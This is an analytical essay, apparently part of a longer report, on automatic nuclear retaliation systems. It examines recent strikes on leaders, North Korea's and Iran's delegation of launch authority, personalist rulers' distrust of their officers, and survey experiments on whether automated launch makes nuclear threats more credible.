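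China's promises leave it some room to change course. In 2024 it agreed with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, but in its 2025 white paper on arms control it returned to a broader phrase about human control of "relevant weapon systems", which does not mention nuclear weapons. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change, though the vaguer wording is not evidence that China has a new automated system.

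Pakistan has both kinds of weakness, and Horowitz suggests that a state like it might be more tempted than others by risky automation. But Pakistan's known response to conventional inferiority is a threat that people would carry out. It has indicated that it might use limited nuclear strikes to end a war it was losing. No Pakistani dead-hand system is publicly known.

Lack of technology probably does not explain why Pakistan has no known machine of this kind, since Soviet engineers designed Perimeter with 1970s electronics. Pakistan may have judged the accident risk too high with India only minutes away by missile, or it may have secretly arranged for officers to act if the leadership is destroyed. It could also have built a machine that outsiders have not discovered, as Perimeter had probably been in service for about eight years when Blair described it in the *New York Times*.

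## Have strikes on leaders since 2020 made automatic retaliation more attractive?

Recent attacks on leaders have given insecure rulers more reason to fear a decapitation strike, but there is no public evidence that these attacks led any nuclear state to automate its retaliation. North Korea, the usual example, adopted its clause on automatic retaliation in September 2022, after only one of the main attacks.

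### The attacks

| Date | Target | Attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2020 | Qassem Soleimani, who ran the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's foreign operations | An American drone struck his convoy at Baghdad airport | Five days later, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops |
| 27 September 2024 | Hassan Nasrallah, leader of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah | Israeli aircraft bombed his underground headquarters in Beirut | Hezbollah fought on, and Iran fired about 180 missiles at Israel four days later |
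| June 2025 | Iran's top military commanders | Israel struck them at the start of a twelve-day war | Iran fired missiles at Israel within a day |
| 3 January 2026 | Nicolás Maduro, president of Venezuela | American special forces seized him in Caracas | No known military retaliation |
| 28 February 2026 | Ali Khamenei, supreme leader of Iran | Israeli missiles hit his compound in Tehran | Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states |

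Khamenei had taken precautions for decades, according to Williams's *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (2026). He never left Iran as supreme leader, rarely spoke live on television, and reportedly moved to a bunker during the 2025 war. But the CIA tracked him for several months and then learned that senior officials would meet at his compound on a Saturday morning. Israel brought its attack forward to catch them there, according to CBS News' *CIA intelligence led to strike that killed Khamenei in Iran, source says* (2026). Williams also cites a Financial Times report that Israel had hacked Tehran's road cameras years earlier and used them to learn the guards' routines.

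The attack also killed the head of the Revolutionary Guard, the defence minister and Khamenei's military adviser. Khamenei was in a different building from the meeting, but Israel hit several places at once, according to The Nightly's *The CIA helped pinpoint a gathering of Iranian leaders. Then Israel struck*. Deputies who are meant to order retaliation after a ruler's death therefore have to be somewhere the enemy is not watching, since being in the next building gives them little protection.

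### What a nuclear-armed ruler might learn

Strikes on leaders since 2020 show that an attacker with good intelligence can now hit a ruler with conventional weapons. This makes such an attack more plausible, because the attacker doesn't have to start a nuclear war. Russia's Perimeter system, which in most accounts waits for nuclear explosions, would not respond to a conventional strike, and a system sensitive enough to respond would give more false alarms.

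The strikes also support the opposite lesson, since none of the five targets had nuclear weapons. 38 North estimates that North Korea had roughly 60 to 100 as of July 2026, and no enemy has tried to kill Kim Jong Un with a missile. Lim Jae-cheon of Korea University told Seol (2026), in *이란 공격 지켜본 김정은, 무슨 생각 하고 있을까?* ("What Is Kim Jong Un Thinking After Watching the Attack on Iran?"), that a war with the North would be damaging for Washington because South Korea and Japan would probably suffer. If he is right, having nuclear weapons already provides most of the deterrence, and automatic retaliation would add little.

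Five cases are weak evidence for this. Attacks on the rulers of nuclear states were rare before 2020 too, and Iran and Venezuela were vulnerable in many other ways. Nuclear weapons have also not protected everyone below the ruler. In December 2024 a bomb planted by Ukraine's security service killed a Russian general in Moscow. The deterrent effect also depends on whether the enemy thinks the weapons would still be fired after the ruler's death. North Korea's clause is meant to remove doubt about that.

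Kim would probably be harder to find than Khamenei was. In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, Bennett (2026) says intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good as it was on Iran's. He also notes that Iran's government survived, although the United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. Bennett considers its survival a bad sign for Washington, which threatens to end Kim's regime if North Korea uses nuclear weapons. That survival should only partly reassure Kim, because he could be killed even if his government survived.

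The attacks on leaders since 2020 suggest that rulers may have underestimated the danger to themselves, but those attacks do not show that automatic retaliation would reduce it.

### Did the attacks cause North Korea's policy?

Four of the five attacks came after North Korea's law, so they cannot have prompted it. Davenport quoted the words "automatically and immediately" in October 2022, more than three years before Khamenei's death. The killing of Soleimani came before the law, but Kim's speech about the law gave a different justification for the nuclear programme, citing South Korea's Kill Chain and related strategies, The Business Standard reported. Fear of a decapitation strike also had an American source, since the Trump administration had reviewed and updated plans for one in 2017, according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward.

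Some newspapers nevertheless described the clause as new. Israel Hayom's *Kim Jong Un's new law sets automatic nuclear strike* (2026) called it a "direct response" to the killing of Khamenei and dated the parliamentary session to the weekend of 10 May, when its story ran, but the assembly had met in March. The News International also put the change after Khamenei's death and cited a briefing by South Korea's spy agency. But the accounts of that briefing in The Korea Times and The Asia Business Daily mention neither Iran nor automatic retaliation. Lawmakers may have told other reporters more, so it is unclear whether the agency linked the change to Khamenei's death.

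Commentators have linked North Korea's retaliation policy to attacks on foreign leaders. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, said that Iran was "the wake-up call" and that the North's leaders must be terrified, according to an agency story in The News International. He accepted that the policy might be older than the constitution. Bulin thought the constitutional changes were probably a reaction to both Maduro's capture and Khamenei's death. These are reasonable guesses about Kim's state of mind, but neither man cites a North Korean official.

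Article 89 of the constitution, which lets Kim delegate nuclear authority, is more likely to be a reaction to the attacks. The assembly amended the constitution on 23 March, 23 days after the attack on Khamenei. That is enough time to add a sentence to a legal text, but hardly enough to build and test a launch system. The sentence may be older, though. According to 38 North, the version released in May probably combines changes from several sessions between 2021 and 2026. The 2023 text that ISW uses for comparison does not mention delegation, and the constitution was offline from March 2024. The assembly could therefore have added the provision at any time between 2023 and March 2026.

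ISW attributes Article 89 to South Korea's strike plans and North Korea's dispersed launchers, both of which predate 2026. Even if Khamenei's death did prompt the article, it only permits delegation to people and does not automate anything.

Kim's own remarks are the best evidence of what he wants others to think he learned. On 4 January 2026, the day after American forces captured Maduro, he watched a hypersonic missile drill and said that the "recent geopolitical crisis and complicated international events" showed why North Korea had to prepare its nuclear forces for war, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Analysts, rather than Kim, linked this to Venezuela, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean leader seems to reference Venezuela*, although Pyongyang separately denounced the capture. The drill was probably not a response to the raid, because a military does not usually organise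 a missile launch in a few hours. India's World's *Beyond the Missile* (2026) notes that the drill took place only hours after the raid and shortly before South Korea's president was due in Beijing.

Kim was more direct in his March speech to the assembly, in which he accused Washington of terrorism and aggression and said that current events taught "what the true guarantee of a state's existence and peace is". Kapoor (2026), in *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program*, interprets this as a lesson from Iran, though Kim did not name Iran, according to Madison365's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea’s decision*. As reported, both remarks defend having nuclear weapons but don't address who or what should launch them.

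### How Iran kept fighting

Iran's forces could retaliate without their leaders because local commanders already had orders. The Revolutionary Guard calls this "mosaic defence". Mohammad Jafari, a former Guard commander, introduced it in 2005, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so it too is older than the attacks. Each of Iran's 31 provinces has a Guard headquarters with its own chain of command, and an analyst quoted by RFE/RL said the provincial units could keep fighting when cut off from Tehran.

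On 1 March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were following general instructions they had received in advance, The National (2026) reported. He also said that Iran had replaced its dead commanders and begun to retaliate less than 12 hours after an earlier attack, apparently that of June 2025, and that its response in 2026 was "even faster", according to Business Today (2026). Araghchi had good reason to make Iran sound resilient, but Iran did fire missiles, and RTÉ reported in April that it could still strike its neighbours.

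This was predelegation with conventional weapons. Iran's forces started firing while Iranian officials were still insisting that Khamenei was alive. They did not wait for confirmation of his death, and Iran did not need a machine to detect it.

The arrangement had drawbacks. Araghchi attributed strikes on Oman to a mistake by autonomous units that the leadership could not reach directly, according to The Soufan Center (2026). On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours. He suggested that units had attacked them under "fire at will" instructions after losing their commanders, The Star (2026) reported. The day before, a three-man leadership council had decided to stop such attacks except in response to attacks from the same country. But missiles and drones were flying towards Gulf states as Pezeshkian apologised, according to OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for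 strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026).

The council may have been unable to stop them. The Revolutionary Guard answers only to the supreme leader, as Michigan Public's *Iran's president defies U.S. demands while apologizing for strikes on neighbors* (2026) points out, and Iran had none that day. A standing order that takes effect when the leader dies has this problem because the person with the clearest right to cancel it is dead.

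Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* argues that Iran probably had not lost control, because its strikes on Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours of the first attack looked like a planned regional operation, which Tehran had threatened before the war. The New Arab's *Iran’s Pezeshkian backtracks on apology after conservative backlash* reports that Pezeshkian also retreated after conservatives criticised him, saying that his apology had expressed concern for people caught up in the conflict.

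Both accounts could be partly true, since a government's advance instructions would set out a planned operation. The strikes on Oman are better evidence of lost control than the strikes on the other Gulf states. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States, so Tehran had little to gain by hitting it.

Iran had made an earlier mistake after Soleimani's death. Hours after it fired at the American bases in Iraq, an air-defence crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

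Some mistakes that are tolerable in a conventional campaign would not be in a nuclear one. Suppose 31 commanders each had nuclear weapons and a 1 per cent chance of misreading events in a crisis and launching wrongly. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful launch would be about 27 per cent (1 − 0.99³¹). The 1 per cent is invented, but the example shows that giving more commanders the ability to launch, which makes retaliation hard to prevent, also creates more opportunities for error.

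Iran's experience is still evidence for relying on people rather than machines if a state wants only to be sure of retaliating. Human commanders with standing orders kept fighting after one of the most thorough decapitation strikes on record. That experience is less encouraging for a state that wants to deter an attack. Israel and the United States had seen Iran retaliate in June 2025 after losing its commanders, and they killed Khamenei eight months later anyway. They evidently thought they could bear the retaliation, and a machine that made the same conventional response more certain would probably not have changed their minds.

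### The leader's death as a trigger

A government has good reason to tie retaliation to an attack on its command system, as North Korea's clause does, rather than to the ruler's death, because it can be hard to tell whether a ruler is dead. Missiles hit Khamenei's compound at about 9.40 on Saturday morning, and President Trump announced his death that night, but Iranian state television did not confirm it until Sunday morning. Williams reports that Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, had not appeared in public by July. A machine that treated a long absence as proof of death might have counted him as dead too.

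Rulers also die naturally, and governments sometimes hide it. Kim Jong Un's father, Kim Jong Il, died of a heart attack in December 2011, and North Korea kept the death secret for two days. A dead-hand system that relied on a regular signal from him would have gone those two days without one, in peacetime.

In a coup, the evidence could look even more like a foreign attack. Plotters might blow up a command post, kill the ruler and cut the telephone lines, all in one night. An automatic launch would then hit a country that had nothing to do with the coup. A ruler afraid of his own officers might have kept the system secret from them, in which case the plotters would not know to switch it off.

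Maduro's capture raises another difficulty, because he was alive but in enemy hands. A system triggered only by the ruler's death would do nothing after a capture, and one triggered by loss of contact with him might launch while he was negotiating his release.

The United States once had standing orders with a similar flaw. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr 2012) describes instructions for an attack in which the president died or disappeared. They called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which country was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a smaller response against only one of the two countries, and answering a conventional attack with conventional weapons. According to the record published by the National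 Security Archive, Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, called the existing arrangement "dangerous". Johnson approved the changes.

Those orders at least required an attack as well as a missing president, and they left the launch to officers. Ankit Panda has suggested that a senior official might authorise North Korea's strikes. That official would first confirm that Kim had been killed in a war, so this arrangement also includes a human check. The check would prevent a launch if Kim died of a heart attack, but it would be less reliable in a coup, because the official confirming his death might be one of the plotters.

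## Would a personalist ruler trust a machine with the launch decision?

A personalist ruler has stronger reasons than most leaders to prefer a machine to his own officers, but in the few known cases such rulers have relied on people. In a *personalist regime*, one ruler controls appointments, the security services and major decisions. Kim Jong Un's North Korea is the clearest example among the nuclear states. Saddam Hussein's Iraq never had nuclear weapons, but it had chemical and biological ones, and his preparations for an attack on his headquarters are unusually well documented.

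### Who holds the keys

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, distinguished two ways of running a nuclear force. Under *assertive control*, officers cannot fire without a code or an order from the leader, which guards against an unwanted launch. Under *delegative control*, subordinates have usable weapons and can fire them on their own if they must, which guards against a failure to launch. Feaver relied largely on deduction because, as he wrote in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, reliable data on emerging nuclear states were scarce.

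The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks the distinction is useful but too rigid. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019), he argues that every state at some point gives someone the ability to use its weapons, whether or not it also gives them the authority. A leader may lock the warheads away in peacetime and hand them to launch crews as war approaches. The crews are then able to fire, even if their orders forbid it. Narang (2020) adds that a change of posture during a crisis affects the risk of deliberate, accidental and unauthorised use.

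A ruler who fears both a foreign attack and a coup will find this handover hard to time. He should hand over early if he expects a decapitation strike, because afterwards it will be too late. But a general with a usable nuclear weapon can bargain with foreign governments, or with the ruler, so a ruler who expects a coup should hand over late or never. Early handover also makes nuclear use more likely even when neither side has crossed the other's red lines, according to *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux 2023).

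Dictators often make the problem worse by weakening their own armies to prevent coups, which is called *coup-proofing*. Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes the usual methods: promoting officers for loyalty instead of skill, restricting their training, making them refer small decisions to their superiors and discouraging units from talking to one another. These methods make a coup harder to organise, but they produce poor candidates for predelegation. An officer chosen for loyalty may be bad at judging whether the capital has been destroyed, and one who isn't allowed to talk to neighbouring units can't check with them.

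### The case for the machine

Horowitz, who cites Talmadge's book, thinks distrust of this kind could push autocrats towards automation. A ruler may see an algorithm as a way to keep military power in his own hands, since it reduces the number of people between him and the launch, even though his desire for control might at first seem a reason to avoid automation. Horowitz's conventional example is a fighter squadron, whose pilots could turn their weapons on the regime. A few loyalists in a central command post could run a robotic squadron instead.

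A machine cannot plot, defect or refuse an order. Refusal matters most after the ruler's death, when he can no longer reward or punish anyone and his officers may prefer to negotiate with the enemy. Suppose ten officers must all obey for a launch to go ahead, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the launch goes ahead 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a machine replaces them and depends on three technicians, each as reliable as an officer, the figure rises to 86 per cent (0.95³).

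The ruler might also want the machine as protection against his own generals. The risk that an automatic system would mistake a coup for a foreign attack could be useful to him. Generals who believed that killing him might start a nuclear war, and bring retaliation on themselves, would have a reason to keep him alive. But he would have to tell them about the machine for this to work, and any plotters would then try to disable it first.

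### The case against it

AI Frontiers argues the opposite, that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to hand over important decisions. Its example is China's "Chairman Responsibility System", which reserves the authority to launch nuclear weapons for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, currently Xi Jinping. This is good evidence that such rulers don't like sharing power with people, but weaker evidence that they would also refuse to delegate the launch decision to a machine, because a ruler who had written the machine's launch conditions himself could regard its launch as his own order.

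A personalist ruler who automated the launch decision would lose control of it mainly if he were alive but out of contact. Suppose a strike cuts every cable to his bunker, and the enemy then offers to stop the war if he goes into exile. An officer who heard about the offer could wait. A dead-hand system built to launch by itself when it lost contact with the leadership would fire anyway, and the enemy's response might then kill the ruler.

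A switch like Perimeter's reduces this problem because the ruler can leave the system off until a crisis. But a crisis is also when he most needs to bargain. He could offer to turn the system off as a concession, but the enemy would have trouble checking that he had. He also could not rely on the system to detect that the two sides were close to a deal.

The ruler must also trust the people who build the machine. Such trust can be badly misplaced, as Saddam's was in Husayn Kamil. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, Kamil married Saddam's favourite daughter and came to control all of his security organisations. He then ran the industries that produced Iraq's missiles and nerve agents, though he had no technical training. By 1990 he was very likely the second most powerful man in the country. In August 1995 he fled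 to Jordan, where he gave useful information to the UN's chief weapons inspector. Within days of his flight, Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

An engineer who defected from a dead-hand programme could tell the enemy what the sensors measured and how to block the signal. The 86 per cent figure is therefore too favourable to the machine, because it is based on the assumption that a disloyal technician does no more harm than a disloyal officer. A single technician could disable the whole system or set it off, whereas an officer who refuses to launch may keep only one launcher from firing, if the launchers can fire separately.

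Even loyal engineers may hide the machine's faults. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) presents recordings of Saddam's meetings that American forces captured in Baghdad. In one from 1984, he worries that his subordinates are afraid to pass bad news up the chain of command. In another, from spring 1991, Kamil tells him that his inner circle had been too scared to report the army's low morale. An engineer in such a government who found that the sensors confused an industrial explosion with a bomb might well keep quiet. This is a good reason for a ruler to distrust the machine, but the same fear could keep him from learning about the fault.

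### What would a dead ruler gain?

It can seem irrational for a ruler to run any risk for revenge he will not live to see. He would face the risk of an accident for as long as the machine was switched on, and the retaliation would probably provoke further attacks on his country and any surviving family.

The threat of automated retaliation is useful to the ruler while he is alive, because an enemy deciding whether to kill him has to consider how likely retaliation is. Suppose the enemy values his death at 10 arbitrary units and expects retaliation to do 15 units of harm. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that his officers will retaliate, the expected harm is 7.5 and the attack looks worthwhile. If it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a machine will retaliate, the expected harm rises to 13.5 and the attack is no longer worthwhile. The ruler benefits every day that the enemy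 is deterred, and the machine never has to fire if deterrence holds.

The objection about revenge helps the case for automation because it also applies to officers. Once the ruler is dead, officers have little to gain from retaliating and could lose their own lives. An enemy can work this out and may expect them to hold back, whereas a machine would follow its launch instructions regardless.

This works only if the enemy is unsure whether the officers would retaliate and would be much surer that the machine would. It also depends on how much damage the enemy expects. If retaliation would do 1,000 units of damage instead of 15, even a 5 per cent chance of it means an expected loss of 50, far more than the 10 units the enemy hopes to gain, so the officers are enough to deter an attack. The argument is therefore strongest for a ruler with few warheads, or one whose enemy has good missile defences,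 and much weaker for a country like Russia.

### Saddam's orders in January 1991

Saddam was president, prime minister, party leader and commander-in-chief at once, and the Iraq Survey Group found that he made major strategic decisions alone. He also took the danger of a nuclear attack seriously before the Gulf War. *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, published in The National Interest, reports that on 29 December 1990 his Revolutionary Command Council discussed civil defence against nuclear strikes on Iraqi cities, and that Iraq practised mass evacuations of Baghdad.

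The commander of Iraq's missile forces described his orders in memoirs that ran in a Jordanian newspaper and survive in English as the CIA's *Iraqi Commander Memoirs on Missiles* (1998). On 8 January 1991 he received instructions to have the "special warheads" ready for use as soon as an order came, or "in the event of a massive strike against Iraq". Four days later Saddam told him that conventional weapons would be the first response to an attack. Saddam also authorised the defence minister and the members of the Regional Command, the Baath party's leadership in Iraq, to order a response, so that operations could continue if his own headquarters came under attack. He later added the armed forces' chief of staff.

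Iraqi officials gave UN inspectors a somewhat different account, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). They said Iraq had delegated authority in advance to launch chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. They had a motive for saying this, because it made the weapons look like a last resort. The inspectors replied that such an arrangement did not rule out other uses, and that some documents and the way Iraq had deployed its missiles pointed to plans for surprise attack.

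The two accounts disagree about the trigger, and the memoirs do not make clear whether everyone on Saddam's list could order the use of special warheads or only conventional ones. But in both accounts Saddam gave the authority to people. In the memoirs, they were party leaders and senior defence officials. Saddam's personal guard was also involved, as the missile commander agreed on codes with one bodyguard and had a direct telephone line to a bodyguard.

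American-led forces began bombing Iraq on 17 January. Most people would call that a massive strike, so a machine programmed with the wording of 8 January could have launched chemical or biological warheads that night. Iraq's missile crews fired only conventional ones. In a talk summarised by the Washington Institute, the historian David Palkki listed the main explanations for Saddam's restraint. Saddam may have believed an American threat of nuclear retaliation or feared that Washington would decide to overthrow him. Alternatively, technical problems and American air power may have left him unable to use the weapons. The first two explanations require a person who could weigh a threat and change his mind.

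Still, Saddam's choice is weak evidence of whether he would have trusted a machine, because he didn't have that option. The missile commander allowed eight hours between an order and the first launches for crews to prepare the rockets, bring equipment to forward shelters and move the launchers into position. The special warheads were scattered around the country. No machine available to Iraq in 1991 could have done this work.

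Iraq does not fit the deterrence argument well either. The inspectors recorded Iraq's statements about the delegation in 1995, four years after the war. If Saddam had not told Washington about the arrangement in 1991, it could not have deterred an attack. He may have relied on vaguer threats for deterrence and delegated only so that his forces could go on fighting.

### Moscow and Pyongyang

The Soviet Union came closer to automated launch than Iraq did, but it was not a personalist regime when engineers developed Perimeter. Senior party officials ruled collectively, and the General Staff was powerful. The leadership reportedly rejected the fully automatic version, so duty officers probably held the authority to launch, not the machine.

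The reason Danilevich gave for the refusal was the danger of accidental war, not the leader's loss of personal control, so the episode does little to directly support the view that rulers refuse to share power with machines. It may even be a warning about personalist regimes, because in Surikov's account the chief of the General Staff had to step in to stop a design that others had approved. If a ruler had filled his high command with frightened loyalists, perhaps nobody would have objected.

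Kim Jong Un is the only one of these rulers who is both personalist and nuclear-armed. Article 89 of the new constitution lets him delegate nuclear authority to a body of people he appoints. The same constitution tightens his control elsewhere by letting him veto laws and dismiss the premier when the assembly is not sitting, and by removing the assembly's power to summon him, as ISW notes. Nobody outside North Korea knows whether he has delegated nuclear authority, and doing so would not stop him from building a machine as well.

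| Case | Who could receive authority | Role of a machine | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Party leaders and senior defence officials | None | Iraq could not have automated its launches |
| Soviet Union, 1980s | Duty officers, in the usual account | Checked for an attack and for contact with the leadership | Not a personalist regime |
| North Korea, 2026 | A command body that Kim appoints | None known | Kim may not have delegated, and could hide a machine |

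These cases slightly favour the view that rulers prefer trusted people to machines, but none shows a personalist ruler rejecting a workable automatic system. They also give little support to the idea that personalist rule drives states to automate, since the only known dead hand came from a country run by committees and a strong general staff. Many scholars would call Putin a personalist ruler, but he inherited Perimeter, so his decision to keep it is weaker evidence than a decision to build it would have been.

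### What would count as evidence

The case that a personalist ruler would trust a machine with the launch decision would be much stronger if one built missiles that could launch without their crews and connected them to sensors instead of a command post. If he put his bodyguards or a relative in charge of the system and kept the regular missile forces away from it, his motive would likely be distrust of his officers. If he left it under the ordinary military command, fear of a foreign attack would be the better explanation.

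If North Korean field commanders practised launching while cut off from Pyongyang, that would be evidence against the view that Kim would give a machine the launch decision, especially if those commanders held their own unlocking codes. So would a purge of missile officers that led Kim to withdraw their authority without automating anything, because Horowitz argues that distrust should make a machine more attractive. A long period without any visible system would be weaker evidence, because Kim would have reasons to hide the details of a machine from his enemies, and perhaps from his own generals.

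## Does a state gain by announcing automatic launch, and must it be true?

A state that builds an automatic launch system may want its enemies to know the system exists, even if it hides how the system works. It may also want them to believe in a system it never built. In theory, an announcement can deter even an attacker who thinks it is probably false, so a state that bluffs could get much of the benefit of automatic launch without the danger of an accident. The experimental evidence for this is weaker than the theoretical case, and a false announcement can also do harm.

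### Why a suicidal threat is hard to believe

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) defined a threat as a speaker's declaration that he will, if the occasion arises, do something he would plainly prefer not to do. One of his examples is a man who says he will blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion has no reason to believe him unless the man has somehow left himself no choice. Schelling distinguished a threat from a warning, such as a householder telling a trespasser that he will call the police. The trespasser believes the warning because the householder would want to call anyway.

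Many nuclear threats are like the one about the window, because a state that uses nuclear weapons against an enemy that can reply in kind invites its own destruction. Some are easier to believe than others. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody thought Churchill had calculated whether it was worth fighting on the beaches, whereas declaring war over Poland was a policy choice. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own capital is easier to believe because it is more like the promise to fight on the beaches. States with weak conventional forces are the most likely to need a threat that is more like the decision over Poland, which is to use nuclear weapons if a conventional war goes badly.

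Schelling's solution is to give up the choice in advance. The United States stationed troops in Europe partly as a "trip wire", to convince Soviet leaders that a war there would involve America whether or not it wanted to fight. Automatic launch goes further by removing the leader's decision altogether, so an enemy no longer has to guess whether the leader would carry out the threat. A computer launches even if doing so is suicidal, unless its programmers made it take the consequences into account.

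A commitment works only if the enemy knows about it. Schelling imagines a robber with six bullets holding up twenty men. The men could disarm him without loss by visibly committing themselves to rush him, but not if he spoke only a foreign language and couldn't understand them. They would also have to promise not to kill him once he surrendered, or he would have no reason to give up. A nuclear threat likewise needs an implicit promise that an enemy who complies will be safe.

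### A certain response and a risky one

Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state creates a risk of nuclear war that nobody wants, rather than claiming that it will start one. For example, both sides may put their forces on alert in a crisis, and a false alarm or a frightened officer could then set off a war. An enemy may back down to escape that risk even if it is sure that neither government would choose to launch.

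*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells Schelling's illustration of two mountain climbers roped together. One climber's threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, he might slip, and the other may give in to get him back to safety.

A state can choose how much risk of all-out war to create. If it creates a one-in-twenty chance and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the odds are still nineteen to one that both will survive. But if a machine almost always fires when the enemy crosses a line, crossing it makes war almost certain. The enemy might cross it because it has misread the threat or can't stop its own forces in time, and a single pilot who strayed across could start the war.

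A real launch machine would combine both kinds of threat, because it would be meant to fire when its conditions were met but could also fire by mistake. The possibility of a mistake may frighten an enemy into giving way, but it also weakens the promise that an enemy who complies will be safe. A state that only wants to create a shared risk doesn't need automation, because it can do that by raising the alert level of its forces.

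### Three experiments on a threat over Estonia

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and more effective. Participants read about an imagined crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still rules Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

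In one version of the story, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would launch the weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO did not. They also rated their support for crossing the line.

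In September 2023, the researchers gave each of 800 British citizens one of the two versions. Automation raised the expected chance of deliberate or automatic nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points. It also nearly doubled the share who strongly opposed crossing the red line, from 10.9 to 20 per cent.

In February 2024 the researchers ran a second study with about 1,060 citizens. They left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let a person override it. In October 2024 they used this milder wording with 117 members of the British parliament. Each MP read both versions, in random order, because differences would otherwise have been hard to detect in such a small sample.

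| Effect of automation on | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Expected accidental use if NATO holds back | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

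The MPs' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to cross the line but did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, since the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Alternatively, MPs may have thought voters would forgive a retreat more easily if they could blame an unprecedented machine.

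A 39 per cent chance of disaster implies the same expected loss whether the person estimating it is confident or guessing, so uncertainty could explain the result only if MPs disliked uncertainty itself. The political explanation fits the figures more easily because it does not require a change in perceived danger, but the experiment tested neither explanation. The effect was also small. Nine per cent of 117 MPs is about ten people, and the average shift was 0.18 on a seven-point scale.

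The answers about accidents complicate the case for automation. The benefit of backing down is the difference between the risk of nuclear use if the threatened country crosses the line and the risk if it does not. In the first study, automation raised both risks by about the same amount, so by the participants' estimates, backing down reduced the risk no more when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. By the MPs' estimates, backing down lowered the risk by about 12 points under human control and about 11 under automation.

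Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could persuade a country to back down, much as the climber gives in when his partner approaches the edge. That makes sense if people expect Russia to switch the machine off once NATO gives way, because the danger of an accident remains as long as the machine is on.

### How much did automation add?

Most of the nuclear threat's effect on MPs came from making it explicit. Before reading either nuclear threat, MPs read a vaguer warning in which Putin told NATO not to attack his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, an explicit threat under human control increased MPs' opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, about twice as much as automation added.

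Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. In the first study, they made the public see Russia as more threatening, raised support for a significant increase in defence spending and lowered support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not add significantly to any of these effects. This may be because attitudes had little room left to shift, since opposition to disarmament was already high after any nuclear threat.

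In their experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the launch system was switched on. A real government would rarely be so sure. The results therefore show only how people respond to automation they know to be real, and an unproven announcement would probably have less effect.

The experiments also tested a threat to protect a conquest, not a promise to retaliate after a decapitation strike. A closer parallel is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and hoped that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought, and sceptics of nuclear blackmail cite the war as evidence that such threats fail. Automation might have made Pakistan's threat more believable, but the British results give little reason to think it would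 have made India back down. In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of participants supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version they read.

Nuclear threats can also be credible when humans control the launch. During the war in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in the south collapsed.

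### Can a state prove that it has the machine?

A state that has automated its launches may be unable to convince anyone that it has. Strategists often compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is software, which is hard to display before a war. If a state automates but can't show it, it can no longer back down, and its opponent doesn't know that.

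Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think a state is very unlikely to share the source code of its automatic launch system, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if it did, it could run a different program the next day. A test launch could show that a command rocket transmits orders, but not that any sensor can launch it. Because a believable claim is useful, states without an automatic system also have a reason to say they have one.

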